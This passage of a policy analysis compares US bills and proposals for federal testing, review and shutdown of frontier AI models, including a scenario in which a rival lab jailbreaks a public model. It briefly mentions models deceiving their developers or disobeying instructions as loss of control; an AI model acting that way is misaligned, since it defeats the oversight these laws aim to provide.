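The oldest of these proposals is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The bill counts publishing weights as a release, so it would apply to open-weight models before publication, when the developer could still withhold them.

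The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The laboratories have secure buildings, scientists with security clearances and some of the world's fastest computers, so they could run many tests without renting machines from the companies under review. They employ biologists as well as physicists, and they can judge whether a model's advice about a weapon would work. Unlike the NSA, they don't break into foreign networks as part of their job.

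The department's disadvantages are less obvious. It took over promoting nuclear power from the Atomic Energy Commission, and its laboratories want advanced AI for their own research. Under the bill, the laboratories would also study subjects they know little about, including threats to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

Hawley and Blumenthal say that tests should give Congress evidence before it chooses permanent rules. The department would have to propose those rules within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is a good reason to begin with testing, but the department could not block a model that did badly. It would give the developer a report, and a developer that had cooperated could still launch the model.

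A *Review* (2025) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News objects that compulsory disclosure would amount to regulation in practice, and that the bill provides no new money. The first objection is partly right, because the bill doesn't say whether a developer must wait for testing to finish before launching. If "taking part" means completing the tests, officials could delay a launch by testing slowly, and the bill has no appeal procedure.

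Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no progress since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* presents the bill as a response to Trump's move away from AI safety.

### The NSA as reviewer

The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA review each model before its release. Commerce would coordinate with the Defense Department and the NSA on the rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

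A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would delay launches by two months at most. It would also let dangerous models through unexamined, which would be a poor outcome if the shortage arose because many models arrived at once.

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November, and it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good case for consulting the NSA but a weaker one for giving it a near veto over releases, because the agency has its own interest in software flaws and limited knowledge of biology.

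### Starting a new agency

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to require AI companies to have a charter, as national banks do. She released an outline for a bill on 1 October. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve larger ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years. They would also have to show in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, and could not sell those systems without federal approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), federal inspectors could also shut a system down by direct order.

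Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business. The comparison is reasonable for the authority's inspectors, but banks don't need a vote of Congress to operate. Requiring one for each large AI company would give Congress a chance to reward friends and punish opponents with every charter. The framework also covers union rights, copyright and company ownership, each of which would attract its own opposition. It doesn't define "AI company", and the report on it describes no way to appeal a shutdown.

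Rasser proposes a narrower agency that would review only the security of models. It would both test models for dangers and have the legal power to act on what it finds. He argues that officials who believe a finding but lack that power will use unsuitable emergency laws, and that they may act on a claim nobody has checked if there is no credible tester. Reviews would take 30 days before release and 72 hours in an emergency.

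Critics expect any such agency to fall under the influence of industry or the president. Rasser replies that this has already happened, because in June one company's unverified claim led the government to close another company's product. The best safeguard he proposes is a requirement for independent validation. He also wants the agency's leaders to serve fixed terms, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss them anyway.

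A new agency would also take time to set up. Congress would have to fund it, the president would have to choose its leaders, and engineers would have to leave better-paid jobs and wait for security clearances. Rasser would shorten the wait by using CAISI as the agency's technical core. But CAISI is small and would still have to hire quickly, and the existing agencies would have to do the work until it did.

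Other proposals are less specific about who should be in charge. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a separate outline under the same name in November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants that agency to be independent.

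### The proposals compared

A dash in the table marks a point on which the published text or summary gives no detail.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Strongest power | Penalty | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension for 45 days, then 90 at a time | Up to $10 million a day; prison | Department hearing; trial court after a final order |
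| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of catastrophe | Halt to release or use | — | Judge decides before any halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, through CISA | Incident outside testing | Shutdown | Up to $20 million a day | Reconsideration; appeals court |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Release of a large model | Compulsory testing | At least $1 million a day | — |
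| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce's rules | Release or substantial change | Changes before release | — | — |
| Jayapal's charter | New authority; Congress for large companies | Release of a high-risk system | Refusal or shutdown | — | — |
| Rasser's agency | New review agency | New model or acute threat | Temporary restriction | — | Courts |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act | NIST | — | Testing and verification | — | — |

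### When a rival reports a jailbreak

Suppose a model like Fable 5 is being sold to the public. Researchers at a competing company get past its safeguards in their own laboratory and tell the government. Nobody has yet used the method in an attack, and the developer replies that other public models can do the same things.

Only Rasser sets a deadline for checking the claim. His agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and would have to give its written conclusion within 30 days, after independent validation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review an incident report from another frontier developer but could ignore one from a member of the public, including an independent researcher with the same evidence.

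Even the rival's report might not qualify, because the FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as access to stolen weights or tampering with them, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer. A jailbreak in a laboratory fits only if it counts as loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. The Under Secretary could still require the developer's evaluator to investigate, but the bill sets no time limit. The evaluator would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but could take weeks to find one.

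The Energy Department could test the jailbreak itself and demand the material it needed. Under the Gottheimer bill, the NSA reviews a model before release or after a substantial change, so the rival's report would not trigger a review. If repairing the safeguards counted as a substantial change, the NSA might spend up to 60 days reviewing the repair while people kept using the faulty version.

The orders officials could issue depend on how bad the jailbreak is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer's point about other public models might not help, because the bill's exemption for information that people can get elsewhere doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model. Yet the bill also requires that a model's help with a weapon be "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that help from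 a competitor's model is public. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

The FRONTIER Act provides no emergency order for a less serious jailbreak. The evaluator could recommend a repair, and the developer would have to explain how it intended to respond, but the bill does not plainly require the repair. Rasser's agency could order a patch and closer monitoring. The Energy Department could only write a report. Jayapal's inspectors could apparently shut the model down at once, since her framework states no threshold for a shutdown.

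Homeland Security would have to wait, because the rival found the jailbreak in a test. If criminals then used the jailbreak to attack a hospital, officials might call this a loss of control, which includes a model disobeying its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. The bill doesn't settle whether a model is out of control when it obeys a malicious user.

The developer could appeal under both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, though under the FRONTIER Act it might wait more than six weeks for a judge. Anthropic's draft would involve a judge before the suspension. Neither Act gives the hospital that relied on the model a right to a hearing or specifies whether a customer could sue. Legion LegalTech would face the same uncertainty if it had to bring its case again.

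The FRONTIER Act also does nothing to check the rival's motives. Deliberately lying to federal officials is already a crime, but the rival could describe a real weakness in the most alarming terms and face no penalty if testers later found it trivial. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by requiring the rival to hand over its full method and letting the developer respond before the department acts, except in an emergency.
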